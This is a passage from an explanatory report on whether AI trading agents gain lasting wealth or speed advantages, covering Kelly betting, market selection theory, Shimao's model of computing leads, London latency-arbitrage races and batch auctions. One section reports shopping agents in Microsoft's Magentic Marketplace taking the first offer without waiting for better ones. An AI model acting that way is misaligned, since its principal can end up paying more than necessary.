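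Fees seem to affect how much these groups bet. Over the year to June 2025, they placed 22.9% of all the money in the pools at Santa Anita in California, but only 11.2% of the money in the pool for picking the winner, where the track charged them an unusually high fee of 11.75%. The figures come from a TrueNicks interview with the president of Elite Turf Club, a company that handles these groups' bets.

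### Three paths for a lead

Let *R* be the leader's wealth divided by a rival's, and let the gap be the difference between their yearly growth rates. Each year, ln *R* changes by the size of the gap, so the lead after many years depends on how the gap changes over time. The table shows three possibilities, each starting with a leader who is twice as rich as the rival. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real market.

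| Path | Yearly gap | *R* after 10 years | *R* after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Growing | 0.1 × ln *R* | 6.6 | 168 |
| Fading | 5% at first, halving every year | 2.15 | 2.15 |

A steady gap of 5% multiplies the ratio of the two traders' wealth by about 2.7 in 20 years, so traders who started as equals would end at 2.7 to 1. This path fits a trader with an advantage that rivals cannot copy and that does not depend on wealth, such as exclusive access to a good data source. Both traders must also reinvest the same share of their earnings.

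On the growing path, the ratio rises from 2 to about 168 because a larger endowment buys better information, which widens the wealth gap further. This is called the endowment channel. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) shows with a formal model that traders with more to invest have stronger reasons to acquire information, and so tend to forecast better. Suppose a data service costs $10,000 a year and adds one percentage point to a trader's return. It is profitable only for a trader with more than $1 million to invest. After the cost, a trader with $10 million gains $90,000 a year, while one with $100,000 loses $9,000.

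Large bettors can also get better terms. Saratoga Living reports that many racetracks let computer-assisted groups bet at the last possible second because the groups wager so much. The groups can then see nearly final odds before they commit their money. According to the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, whose sources asked not to be named, these bettors also get rebates on some of their bets. A larger bankroll therefore helps a group earn a better return on each dollar, which enlarges the bankroll further.

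But the growing path probably cannot last. The gap in the table grows from 7% a year to 51% by year 20, which would require the leader's information edge to keep growing with its wealth. That edge has a limit, because nobody can know more than the actual result. With a perfect wire, the wealth of Kelly's gambler already grows by 0.693 nats per bet, and no further spending can raise that rate. A leader may follow this path for some years, and then the gap may level off or shrink. The path also requires a head start, because ln *R* is zero when *R* is 1, so two equally wealthy agents would stay equal.

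If the gap halves every year, the yearly gaps add up to only about 7.2%. A leader that began with the same wealth as its rival would end up about 7.5% richer, and one that began twice as rich would end up 2.15 times as rich. The leader would keep its early gains, but they would stop growing. A computing lead may fade partly because rivals might buy the same model, copy the leader's method or work out the leader's information from market prices.

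To tell these paths apart, researchers would need to follow the same traders for years and measure the gap repeatedly, which nobody has done for AI agents.

### When the best forecaster ends up with everything

Economists have long asked a similar question about human traders. Do markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs, leaving those with right beliefs to set prices? The market selection hypothesis is that they do. Blume and Easley proved an important version of it in 1992, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews that result and later ones.

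The 1992 theorem assumes that everyone saves the same share of their wealth. Under that assumption, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, end up with all the wealth in the market. If nobody invests this way, the most accurate forecaster may still lose to someone with worse forecasts by investing badly, for example by taking too much risk.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save, but assumed that they all value the future equally relative to the present. Under that assumption, accurate forecasters prosper and inaccurate ones disappear. Blume and Easley later extended this to a broad class of markets and found that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives. Roughly, traders sell what they would receive in futures they consider impossible and buy more in futures they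 expect, so only the accurate ones end up owning something in the future that occurs.

The later theorem also assumes complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. Without complete markets, it can fail. If optimists push up the price of an asset, an accurate trader may sensibly decide to save less and spend more. Because they save so little, the accurate trader slowly disappears from the market even though their forecasts were right.

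A trader with better information may not keep the advantage, because other traders can learn the information from prices. If prices reveal everything, paying for information gives no advantage. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, found that how a trader gathers information affects survival, but that the effect depends on the kind of information. The review by Blume and Easley also describes a model in which informed traders pay for information and uninformed traders survive.

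Easley and colleagues extended the analysis to learning algorithms, which are closer to AI agents. They found that a learner survives only if its total shortfall against every competitor stays bounded. On the fading path, the rival's total shortfall levels off at 7.2%, so it survives. On the steady path, the shortfall grows without limit, so the rival's share of the market shrinks towards zero.

A gap can also shrink slowly enough to wipe out the rival in theory but too quickly to matter much in practice. If the gap is 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.7% in the third and so on, the yearly gaps add up without limit, and the leader eventually owns everything. Yet the lead is only about 20% after 20 years and 45% after a thousand. The theorems describe where a market ends up if nothing changes, but getting there could take longer than a human lifetime.

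### Where a lead leaks away

In these models, wealth changes hands only through investment. In practice, money also enters and leaves by other routes, each of which can slow or stop a compounding lead.

Consumption is the simplest way for a lead to stop growing. Suppose a leader earns 10% a year and a rival earns 5%. If the leader's owner spends 5% of the leader's fortune every year and the rival's owner spends nothing, the ratio between the two fortunes stays the same. Firms can also lose a lead by paying dividends. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends pay out so much that a run of losses can bankrupt any of them.

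Taxes slow the growth of a lead only if they take a larger share of the winner's wealth. A 2% tax on everyone's wealth cancels out of the ratio between two traders' wealth, just as the odds do. A 20% tax on gains cuts returns of 10% and 5% to 8% and 4%, which narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to 4. After 20 years, the wealth ratio between two traders who started equal is 2.2 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

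New entrants reduce the leader's share of the market, though they don't change the ratio of wealth between two existing traders. Some have better information than the leader. Others bring money but little information, like many people who bet only on the Kentucky Derby each year, and give skilled bettors someone new to win from. Qian's market had no entrants, so the winners ran out of traders to win from. A real racetrack gets new bettors every week, which helps explain how professionals can keep making money there without ever owning the whole pool.

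Outside capital can help either a new entrant or the leader. An entrant with a good forecasting method and little money can borrow, or manage other people's savings, and catch up much faster than by reinvesting its own profits. But investors also tend to fund recent winners, which would let a leader grow faster than its own returns allow. Blume and Easley note that the result depends on whether investors understand which firms are good. If they do, bad firms never get funded, but mistaken investors can keep a bad firm going until their own money runs out.

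### A town where the money stayed put

Agents may not reinvest at all. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) of Karela Technologies simulated a town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents who worked, shopped and in some cases ran businesses. Most simulations covered two weeks of simulated time, and all the agents in each one used the same language model.

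In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. After thirteen simulated days, they had spent only about 3.3% of the money, while people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Business owners also kept almost all of the extra money from tourism. When the researchers raised the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages rose by only 3%, too little to distinguish from chance.

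Wealth ranks barely changed in two weeks. The correlation between agents' starting and final ranks was 0.964, where 1 would mean that no agent changed places. In longer simulations it fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, though the 26-week figure comes from a single run. Inequality also fell slightly in that run. The richest tenth held 51% of the wealth at the end, compared with an average of 58% in the two-week simulations.

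In Qian's market, agents had to divide their money among bets in every round, so a better-informed agent's lead compounded automatically. The agents in Pokhara could leave their money in the bank, and mostly did, so their starting advantages lasted for a while but did not compound. Since every agent in a simulation used the same model, the experiment cannot show what would happen if a few had a much better one. When the researchers switched all 100 agents to another model, median wealth fell by 23% and inequality rose by about 6%, so how much agents save, spend and invest may depend heavily on the model.

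The town's design may also have kept money from circulating. Menus started with preset prices, and the agents changed prices only about 18 times per simulation out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding business owners they can raise wages might be enough to get money circulating, but they did not test this.

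## AI traders that learn from each other's prices: what a computing lead is worth

In Qian's betting market, the agents chose their bets before they saw that round's odds, so a badly informed agent could learn nothing from a well-informed one. Share traders see the price before they buy and can learn from it. The more they learn from prices, the less a computing lead is worth.

### Why anyone pays to be informed

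Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out whether a company's new factory is running well. A trader pays, learns that it is, and buys the shares. If the price immediately rises to exactly what the shares are worth, everyone else gets the information free and the trader has wasted $50,000. Nobody would pay again, so prices would reflect no research. But then the first trader to do some research could make a lot of money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that a market with perfectly revealing prices has no equilibrium, because traders would stop paying for research if others were doing it and start again if nobody was.

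Their solution is noise in the supply of shares, which varies for reasons unrelated to the company, such as some owners needing cash. A high price may then mean good news, or just that few people happen to be selling. Because the price reveals only part of what informed traders know, research can pay for itself.

As more traders pay for research, each gains less from it, because those who did not pay can infer more from the price and there are fewer of them to profit from. In the model, traders keep paying until the gain just covers the cost. Informed and uninformed traders are then equally well off, so the informed have no extra profit to reinvest in a bigger lead.

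That result assumes all traders can buy the same information at the same cost. A trader who can buy it for less, or buy information that others cannot, keeps the difference as profit.

### A market where everyone has the same data

The informed traders in that model buy a fact that others lack. A computing lead works differently, because two traders can download the same company reports and one can get more out of them. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models this kind of lead. Each round of trading goes as follows:

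1. Everyone receives the same public record of past prices, past payouts and economic indicators.
2. Each investor also gets a private clue about conditions that affect the next payout, such as news from a supplier. The clues are partly wrong, and each investor's clue has its own error.
3. Each investor's forecasting program combines the clue with the public record. In the main calculation, the weaker program reads only the two newest indicators. The stronger one also reads the previous three rounds of indicators, prices and payouts.
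4. Investors state how much they want to hold at each possible price, which lets them take account of what the price reveals. Their orders meet random buying and selling from outside, and a single price balances the two.
5. That price joins the public record, and investors may retrain their programs on it.

### The value of extra computation

For an investor too small to move the price, Shimao derives an exact value for switching from the weaker program to the stronger one:

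value of extra computation = *I*(*D*; *M* | *p*, *s*, *F*) ÷ *γ*

*D* is the asset's next payout, and *M* is the extra public history that only the stronger program can process. The vertical bar means "given", and after it comes what the investor already has: the price *p*, the private clue *s* and the weaker program's reading of the public record, *F*. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *M* reduces uncertainty about *D*, measured in nats as it was for Kelly's private wire. Extra computing is therefore valuable only if it gives the investor information about the payout that the price, the clue and *F* do not.

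The last symbol, *γ*, is risk aversion. A trader who would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss for $10,000 has a *γ* of about 1/100,000 per dollar. A more cautious trader has a higher *γ*, takes smaller positions and so earns less from the same forecast.

The formula assumes that payouts and signals follow normal distributions and that investors forecast correctly. *I* is then half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the weaker forecast's variance (its average squared error) to the stronger forecast's variance. If the stronger program cuts the variance by 20%, *I* is 0.112 nats, worth about $11,200 a round to the trader above. If rivals then adopt the same program, their trades put some of its analysis into the price, which improves the weaker forecast too. If the stronger program now cuts the variance by only 10%, it is worth about $5,300 a round.

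Wealth does not appear in the formula, because Shimao assumes that investors have the same *γ* however rich they become. In practice, large funds can usually take larger risks. A fund with a *γ* ten times smaller would value the same upgrade at about $112,000 at first and $53,000 later. If the program costs $8,000 a round, the small trader buys it at first and then drops it, while the large fund keeps buying it. As the benefit falls, the strongest computing can therefore end up with fewer, larger funds. This follows from the formula, but Shimao did not simulate it. The small trader also loses less by going without the program, since it can now learn part of the analysis from the price.

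### What happened to prices and to the benefit

In the benchmark calculation, all investors start with the weaker program. Then one group, which makes up 55% of the market, switches to the stronger one. The table compares the market before the switch with two cases after it. In the first, investors keep the forecasting rules they had when the new program arrived. In the second, everyone retrains on the new prices.

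| Measure | Before the switch | After, rules fixed | After, everyone retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of new private information in the price | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| What the price adds for a strong forecaster (nats) | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| What the price adds for a weak forecaster (nats) | 0.357 | 0.544 | 0.484 |
| Benefit of upgrading (model units) | 0.0233 | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

Precision here means how clearly the price separates investors' private clues from random trading. It falls by 16% after retraining because the upgraded investors rely less on their clues. If a program has already inferred strong sales from published reports, a supplier's good news changes its forecast less, so the investor buys fewer shares in response. Better forecasts also lead investors to trade more on a given change in forecast, which partly offsets this effect. In the upgrading group, the clue's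 weight in the forecast falls from 0.197 to 0.125, but the trading response to the clue falls only from 0.53 to 0.42.

Someone who can already do the advanced analysis therefore learns less from the price. A weak forecaster learns about 36% more from it than before, because the stronger programs' trades reflect conclusions that the weak forecaster could not reach.

Most of the later loss of precision comes from investors who never upgraded. When Shimao let only these investors retrain, precision fell from 2.26 to 1.99. When only the upgraded investors retrained, it rose slightly, to 2.27. The upgraded investors' new program changed the price history, and the other investors learned from that history to trade less on their own clues.

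The benefit of upgrading falls by 56% with retraining and by 74% without it. These figures leave out the cost of computing, and the benefit is measured in units that have no dollar value. Shimao varied the model's settings 180 times, and 147 of the versions reached a valid equilibrium. In all 147, strong forecasters learned less from prices, weak forecasters learned more, and the benefit of upgrading fell.

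Shimao's theorem also covers the case in which other people's upgrades make the weaker program's forecasts worse and leave the stronger program's unchanged. Each upgrade then makes the next one more valuable, which could lead to an arms race.

Investors in the benchmark fit their forecasts perfectly. To test imperfect fitting, Shimao built markets in which small neural networks learned from limited data. The weaker network had 200 adjustable numbers and the stronger one 4,260. After six rounds of retraining, the benefit of the stronger network was 0.0213 if nobody else in the investor's group used it, 0.0160 if half did and 0.0119 if all did, a fall of 44%. The benefit shrank with wider use in all three training runs. But three runs are few, and even the stronger network is tiny compared with a language model, so the 44% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real market.

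Judging by these figures, about half the group would buy the stronger network if it cost 0.016 a round. If it cost less than 0.0119, everyone in the group would buy it, and no member would have a computing lead over another. The first investor to upgrade gains the most, and the gain shrinks as others follow. This resembles the fading path in the betting model, except that here other investors' upgrades close the gap.

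### Two tests outside the simulations

Shimao also tested on real financial data whether prices help a weak forecaster more than a strong one. Two statistical models predicted how far American companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts, in 58,807 cases from 2018 to 2025. One used a simple method with 14 inputs, the other a more flexible method with 54. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return to both models reduced the simple model's average squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by 0.14%.

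This supports the theory's claim that prices substitute for analysis, though both improvements are small. The richer model had more data as well as a better method, so the test does not isolate the effect of computing power. The test also has no data on which investors used AI, so it cannot show whether adoption changes prices or makes upgrades less valuable.

The second test compared how much GPT-5.2 and a newer language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, relied on a private clue. Both models received anonymous accounts for 50 company-quarters, and the clue was an invented research note that predicted either good or bad earnings. When the models also had the company's past share returns, GPT-5.2 moved its forecast by 0.749 for each unit of change in the note, and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.707, about 6% less. Without the returns, the gap between the models was about half as large.

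That fits the theory only loosely. Both models relied on the note more, not less, when they had the extra public data. In an earlier check on 20 other company records, most of the gap between the models remained when Shimao secretly replaced the company-specific part of the returns with another company's. The newer model's smaller response may therefore have little to do with what it learned about the company. Neither test measures whether the benefit of upgrading falls, a result that comes from the theory and the simulations.

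### Why others can catch up

How long a computing lead lasts depends partly on how quickly the same ability becomes cheap. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, analysis that costs a fund $100,000 today would cost a rival about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two.

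Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives a fall of 5 to 10 times a year and warns that benchmarks may exaggerate it. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on less familiar tasks, a weakness that could be expensive in trading.

Rivals can also do without the leading developers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, even those small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip are at most a year behind, so a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

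The formula implies this even more strongly for a trader. Once most of the market can do a piece of analysis, the price already reflects much of it, so repeating the analysis earns little, however cheap it has become, and a fund that wants to keep its lead has to keep buying newer analysis.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive for AI developers, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A fund that can always afford the newest model could stay some months ahead of its rivals indefinitely, replacing each lead as it fades. The fund profits from this only if each model earns back its price before rivals catch up.

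Demand for computing may also grow faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the amount of text the world's AI chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In a shortage, the buyers with the most money or the longest contracts would get computing first.

Developers also face large fixed costs. Training a model costs the same however many customers use it. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on computing for training and research, and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue that year, so its training and research computing equaled about 91% of revenue. For a developer with ten times the revenue, the same spending would equal about 9%.

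Yet this did not stop Anthropic from catching up. It was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and it expected to lose $5.2 billion that year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* shows that by 2026 it had nearly closed the gap in revenue. In the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A computing lead is evidently not secure against a rival that can raise billions, though it may keep other rivals from ever getting close enough to compete.

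Cheaper AI models do not help a trader who is not allowed to buy them. *Washington vets OpenAI clients, capital flees India, and engineers debug ghosts* (2026), a June issue of the newsletter Best Practice AI, reported that the US government had begun to require its approval for all new customers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models. The newsletter summarises other outlets' news, so it is weak evidence for how such a rule works. Anthropic also restricts access itself. In November it made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available but offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that apply for it, in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research.

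If only a few traders could use the best model, prices would reflect its analysis more slowly, and the benefit would stay closer to the 0.0233 in Shimao's benchmark than to the 0.0102. The Mythos restriction probably has no such effect. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so approval to use Mythos is unlikely to give a fund better forecasts. A restriction on the underlying model would matter much more.

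### When models help to build their successors

Developers also use their agents to do AI research. In principle, this could directly compound an advantage, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

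In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. When Epoch AI asked that month whether AI could automate AI research, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "not yet". But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

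Anthropic's figure and DeepMind's October report could both be right, because one measures the share of work that AI leads and the other measures the overall speed of research. Suppose AI does 26% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Research then takes about 77% of the original time, which makes it only 1.3 times faster. The slowest remaining steps, such as long training runs or decisions that need a person, limit the overall speed.

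Even a large speed-up would not necessarily widen the gap between developers. If rivals' agents help them just as much, everyone moves faster and the gap in months may shrink. The leader extends its lead only if its models, including those it has not yet released, help it more than its rivals' models help them. The statements from Anthropic and DeepMind do not show whether this is happening, since neither compares the company's gain with a competitor's.

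As long as Anthropic or OpenAI sells the same model to every fund, its progress gives no fund an advantage over another that pays for the same service. A developer's lead would give a single trader an advantage only if the developer sold that trader exclusive access or traded on its own account.

### Equal computing power and unstable games

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) gives a mathematical example in which a market is least calm when nobody has a computing lead. Two agents play Matching Pennies, a game in which each shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each agent commits in advance to a pattern of moves that repeats forever, and more computing power allows a longer pattern. At first, both agents must use their full computing power.

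If the patterns have the same length, they line up the same way every time they repeat. At least one agent wins no more than half the rounds, and it could win all of them by switching to a pattern that answers the other move by move. The other agent then wants to switch, and so on without end. If the lengths are 100 and 101, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other equally often, so neither agent can tailor its moves to the other's. Li and Deng prove that, in every two-player game with finitely many moves, a stable outcome becomes possible as the patterns get longer. But if agents may use shorter patterns than they are capable of, the agent with the longer pattern can cut it to the other's length and answer move by move. If that agent is already winning nearly every round, the other can do better by reversing each of its own moves. One of them therefore always wants to switch,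 so Matching Pennies has no stable outcome however powerful the agents are.

Li and Deng interpret the endless switching as trade, which is a stretch because the game has no goods or prices and the agents cannot react to each other during play. The switching does show that equal computing power does not guarantee stability. Shimao's neural markets did not fully settle either. With fresh training data, some of the investors' trading rules were still drifting after twelve rounds of retraining, though the amount of private information in prices stayed close to its earlier level.

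## The speed race on stock exchanges

In Shimao's model, a better forecasting program loses value as rivals buy it, because their trades move the price to reflect its forecasts. Speed does not lose value in this way. High-frequency trading firms spend heavily on cables, microwave links and buildings next to exchanges to get their orders in first. High-frequency trading is probably the best-measured market in which machines already compete on something money can buy.

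### One race, step by step

Most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and process new messages one at a time in order of arrival. Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 500 shares at £5.00. The price of a related futures contract then jumps in Chicago, and everyone who follows the share can see it is now worth £5.01. The offer at £5.00 has become a stale quote, meaning its price is out of date.

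1. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. At the same moment, five trading firms send orders to buy 500 shares at £5.00.
3. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first.
4. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gets shares worth £2,505 for £2,500. The market maker loses £5, and the other four firms get nothing.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. The winner does not need a better forecast, because all six firms saw the same news. If they are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time only one time in six, so it loses about £4.17 on average each time such news arrives. To cover these losses, it sells at slightly higher prices and buys at slightly lower ones, and ordinary investors pay the difference.

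### Faster rivals, same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied the race to exploit price gaps between two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in and around New York. When the price of one jumps, some quotes for the other are briefly out of date. The median opportunity to profit from this gap shrank from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed roughly constant. Budish and colleagues estimated that this trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

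The profit survived because it depends on the size of price jumps, which faster computers do not reduce. If every firm halves its reaction time, the shares in the example are still worth a penny more than the stale quote, and the first firm to trade still makes £5. A firm that kept its 2005 equipment would win almost nothing by 2011, but firms that upgraded could still profit.

### Who wins in London

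Researchers had found it hard to measure latency arbitrage across a whole market because ordinary exchange data omit failed orders and record only a race's winner. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) analysed 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British shares from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

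The study counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote at almost the same time and at least one failed. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would probably have been fewer than four such coincidences a day. The winner most often beat the next message by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

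The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner within a second because the price moved back. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races together were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure, which excludes futures, currencies and bonds, could be from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

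The races act like a small tax on other investors. Race profits equal 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading, or 0.53 if trades in the races are excluded. At about half a basis point, an investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays 50p, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion pays £50,000. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households saving for retirement need not worry about this cost, but that large investors lose significant sums.

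Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races. Together they took about 80% of the shares that changed hands in races, but supplied only 42% of the quotes that the winners hit. Four of the six took about five times as much as they supplied. In the most common kind of race trade, which made up 34% of the volume, one of those four hit a quote from a firm outside the top six.

### Whether a speed lead lasts

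No single firm dominated. The most successful firm won 21% of the races and was the first to miss out in another 18%. The second most successful won 18% and was the first to miss out in 27%. In Qian's betting market, by contrast, one agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the money. Among the leading firms, the result of any one race may be close to random. About 4% of the time, the exchange's equipment processed the later message first.

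These firms stay close partly because they can buy the same technology. Suppose six equally fast firms share the British prize of £60 million a year, so each takes £10 million. One pays £5 million for a faster link and wins nearly every race until the other five buy the link too. Each firm then takes £10 million a year again, but has spent £5 million on the link. The total prize has not changed, but much of it now goes to the companies that build the links.

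A speed advantage is also harder to scale up with more money than a bettor's information advantage. Kelly's gambler can bet more as he gets richer. A trading firm that wins a race can still take only the shares on offer in the next stale quote, and it gains about £2 on average from doing so, whether it has £10 million or £10 billion. It can reinvest in speed or enter more markets, but once it wins most of the races in a market, it has little more to gain there. Speed therefore seems more likely to give a few firms a steady profit than a lead that keeps growing.

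Smaller firms still find it hard to catch up. A firm that is slightly too slow loses almost every race, so it must match the leaders' spending before it earns anything. A firm that trades on 20 exchanges can also spread the cost of its engineers and software across them. Aquilina and colleagues cite research by Baron and others, based on Swedish data, which found that relatively faster firms earned significantly more. But nine weeks of London data can't show whether the six leading firms of 2015 had been ahead for long, or whether they still are. The data are better evidence of concentration within a small group than of lasting dominance by any one firm.

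### From fast trading to fast bargaining

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-frequency negotiation between AI agents could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today. They also think agents could use the extra computing to reach agreements that better fit what people want. The speed race on stock exchanges has no such benefit, because the faster firms only take a profit that someone would have taken anyway.

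Fast bargaining becomes a race only if the first to make an offer tends to win. If a buyer's agent waits for every offer and picks the best, sellers have little reason to hurry. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do in an artificial market that Microsoft built. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

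Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time, without waiting for a better one.

This is strong evidence that early offers win, but weaker evidence that they beat better ones. The researchers used three identical businesses in a related test of search rankings, and if the competing proposals in this test were equally good too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. But if one restaurant offers a meal for $22 after a second and another offers the same meal for $18 two seconds later, an agent that accepts the first offer immediately makes its principal pay $4 more. The second restaurant would then gain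 more from a faster agent than from a lower price, and Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race for response speed.

Newer models may do better, at least when they see all the options together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels listed side by side. Only five chose the first position 88% to 100% of the time, and none of those five had more than 8 billion parameters. Most of the others responded clearly to price and quality. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, still found a strong bias towards options near the top. Both studies concern the order of a list, so a model that compares two hotels on one page might still accept the first offer if the second has not arrived yet.

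### Fast agents and good agents

Language models are too slow for the races in London. Even a model that answers in 0.7 seconds takes about 70,000 times as long as a winning margin of 10 microseconds. They could still race each other in slower markets, such as those for hotel rooms or second-hand goods. Unlike switching to a microwave link, switching to a smaller, faster model usually means worse decisions.

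In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated trading game, using one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares. They made models faster by storing the numbers inside them less precisely, which also makes the models less accurate. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Time per decision | Return in the simulated day |
|---|---|---|
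| 14 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.30 seconds | 17.2% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 0.80 seconds | 23.1% |
| Same model, 20% of layers cut to 4 bits | 0.71 seconds | 26.5% |
| Same model, 40% of layers cut to 4 bits | 0.62 seconds | 12.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 0.39 seconds | −12.9% |

The large model earned more as compression made it faster, until the compression began to worsen its decisions. The small model was the fastest in the table and lost money. The game's rules gave faster agents better prices, so the advantage of speed was built into the experiment rather than tested by it. The results do show that a fast agent with poor judgement can lose more by acting more often.

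People who build negotiating agents already trade some quality for speed. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in a bargaining game, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash even though the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had done slightly better in simulations, because Pro took more than 40 seconds to answer and each turn lasted 60 seconds. A principal with enough money may not have to choose, because more or faster chips can run a large model quickly. In a market that rewards early offers, that principal's agent could be both better and faster than its rivals.

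### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues argue that exchanges' rules cause the speed race, and that changing them could end it. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous. It then executes all trades at the single price where supply equals demand.

Suppose the news in the earlier example arrives halfway through an interval. The market maker now has 50 milliseconds to cancel its offer, thousands of times longer than the margin that usually decides a London race. If it still fails to cancel, the five trading firms gain nothing by arriving first, so they have to outbid each other. This pushes the price up towards £5.01, so the market maker gets close to what the shares are worth. A firm that reacts 10 microseconds faster than everyone else benefits only when news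 arrives in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. Investors in their data paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, of which about 0.53 basis points covered losses from races. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote that batching would encourage market makers to offer more shares at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely, but they did not claim that it would prevent a collapse on the scale of May 2010.

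One objection is that the gain is too small to justify rebuilding the market. Electronic trading has made investing much cheaper overall, and half a basis point is a minor cost by comparison. In 2016, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London data show otherwise, but they come from one exchange in 2015, and Budish co-wrote both the proposal and the study that measures its benefits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading rules, concludes that later findings refine the case for batch auctions but do not overturn it.

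A harder problem is that an exchange might lose business if it is the only one to switch to auctions. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If one of them waits a tenth of a second to hold an auction while the rest trade continuously, prices on the other venues can change before the auction takes place, and traders who want an immediate deal will go to a competitor. Exchanges also have little reason to switch, because modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a summary of a talk by Budish on the website of a16z crypto, an investment firm. The firms that win the speed race also have an interest in keeping the present rules, and they have billions of dollars a year to defend them.

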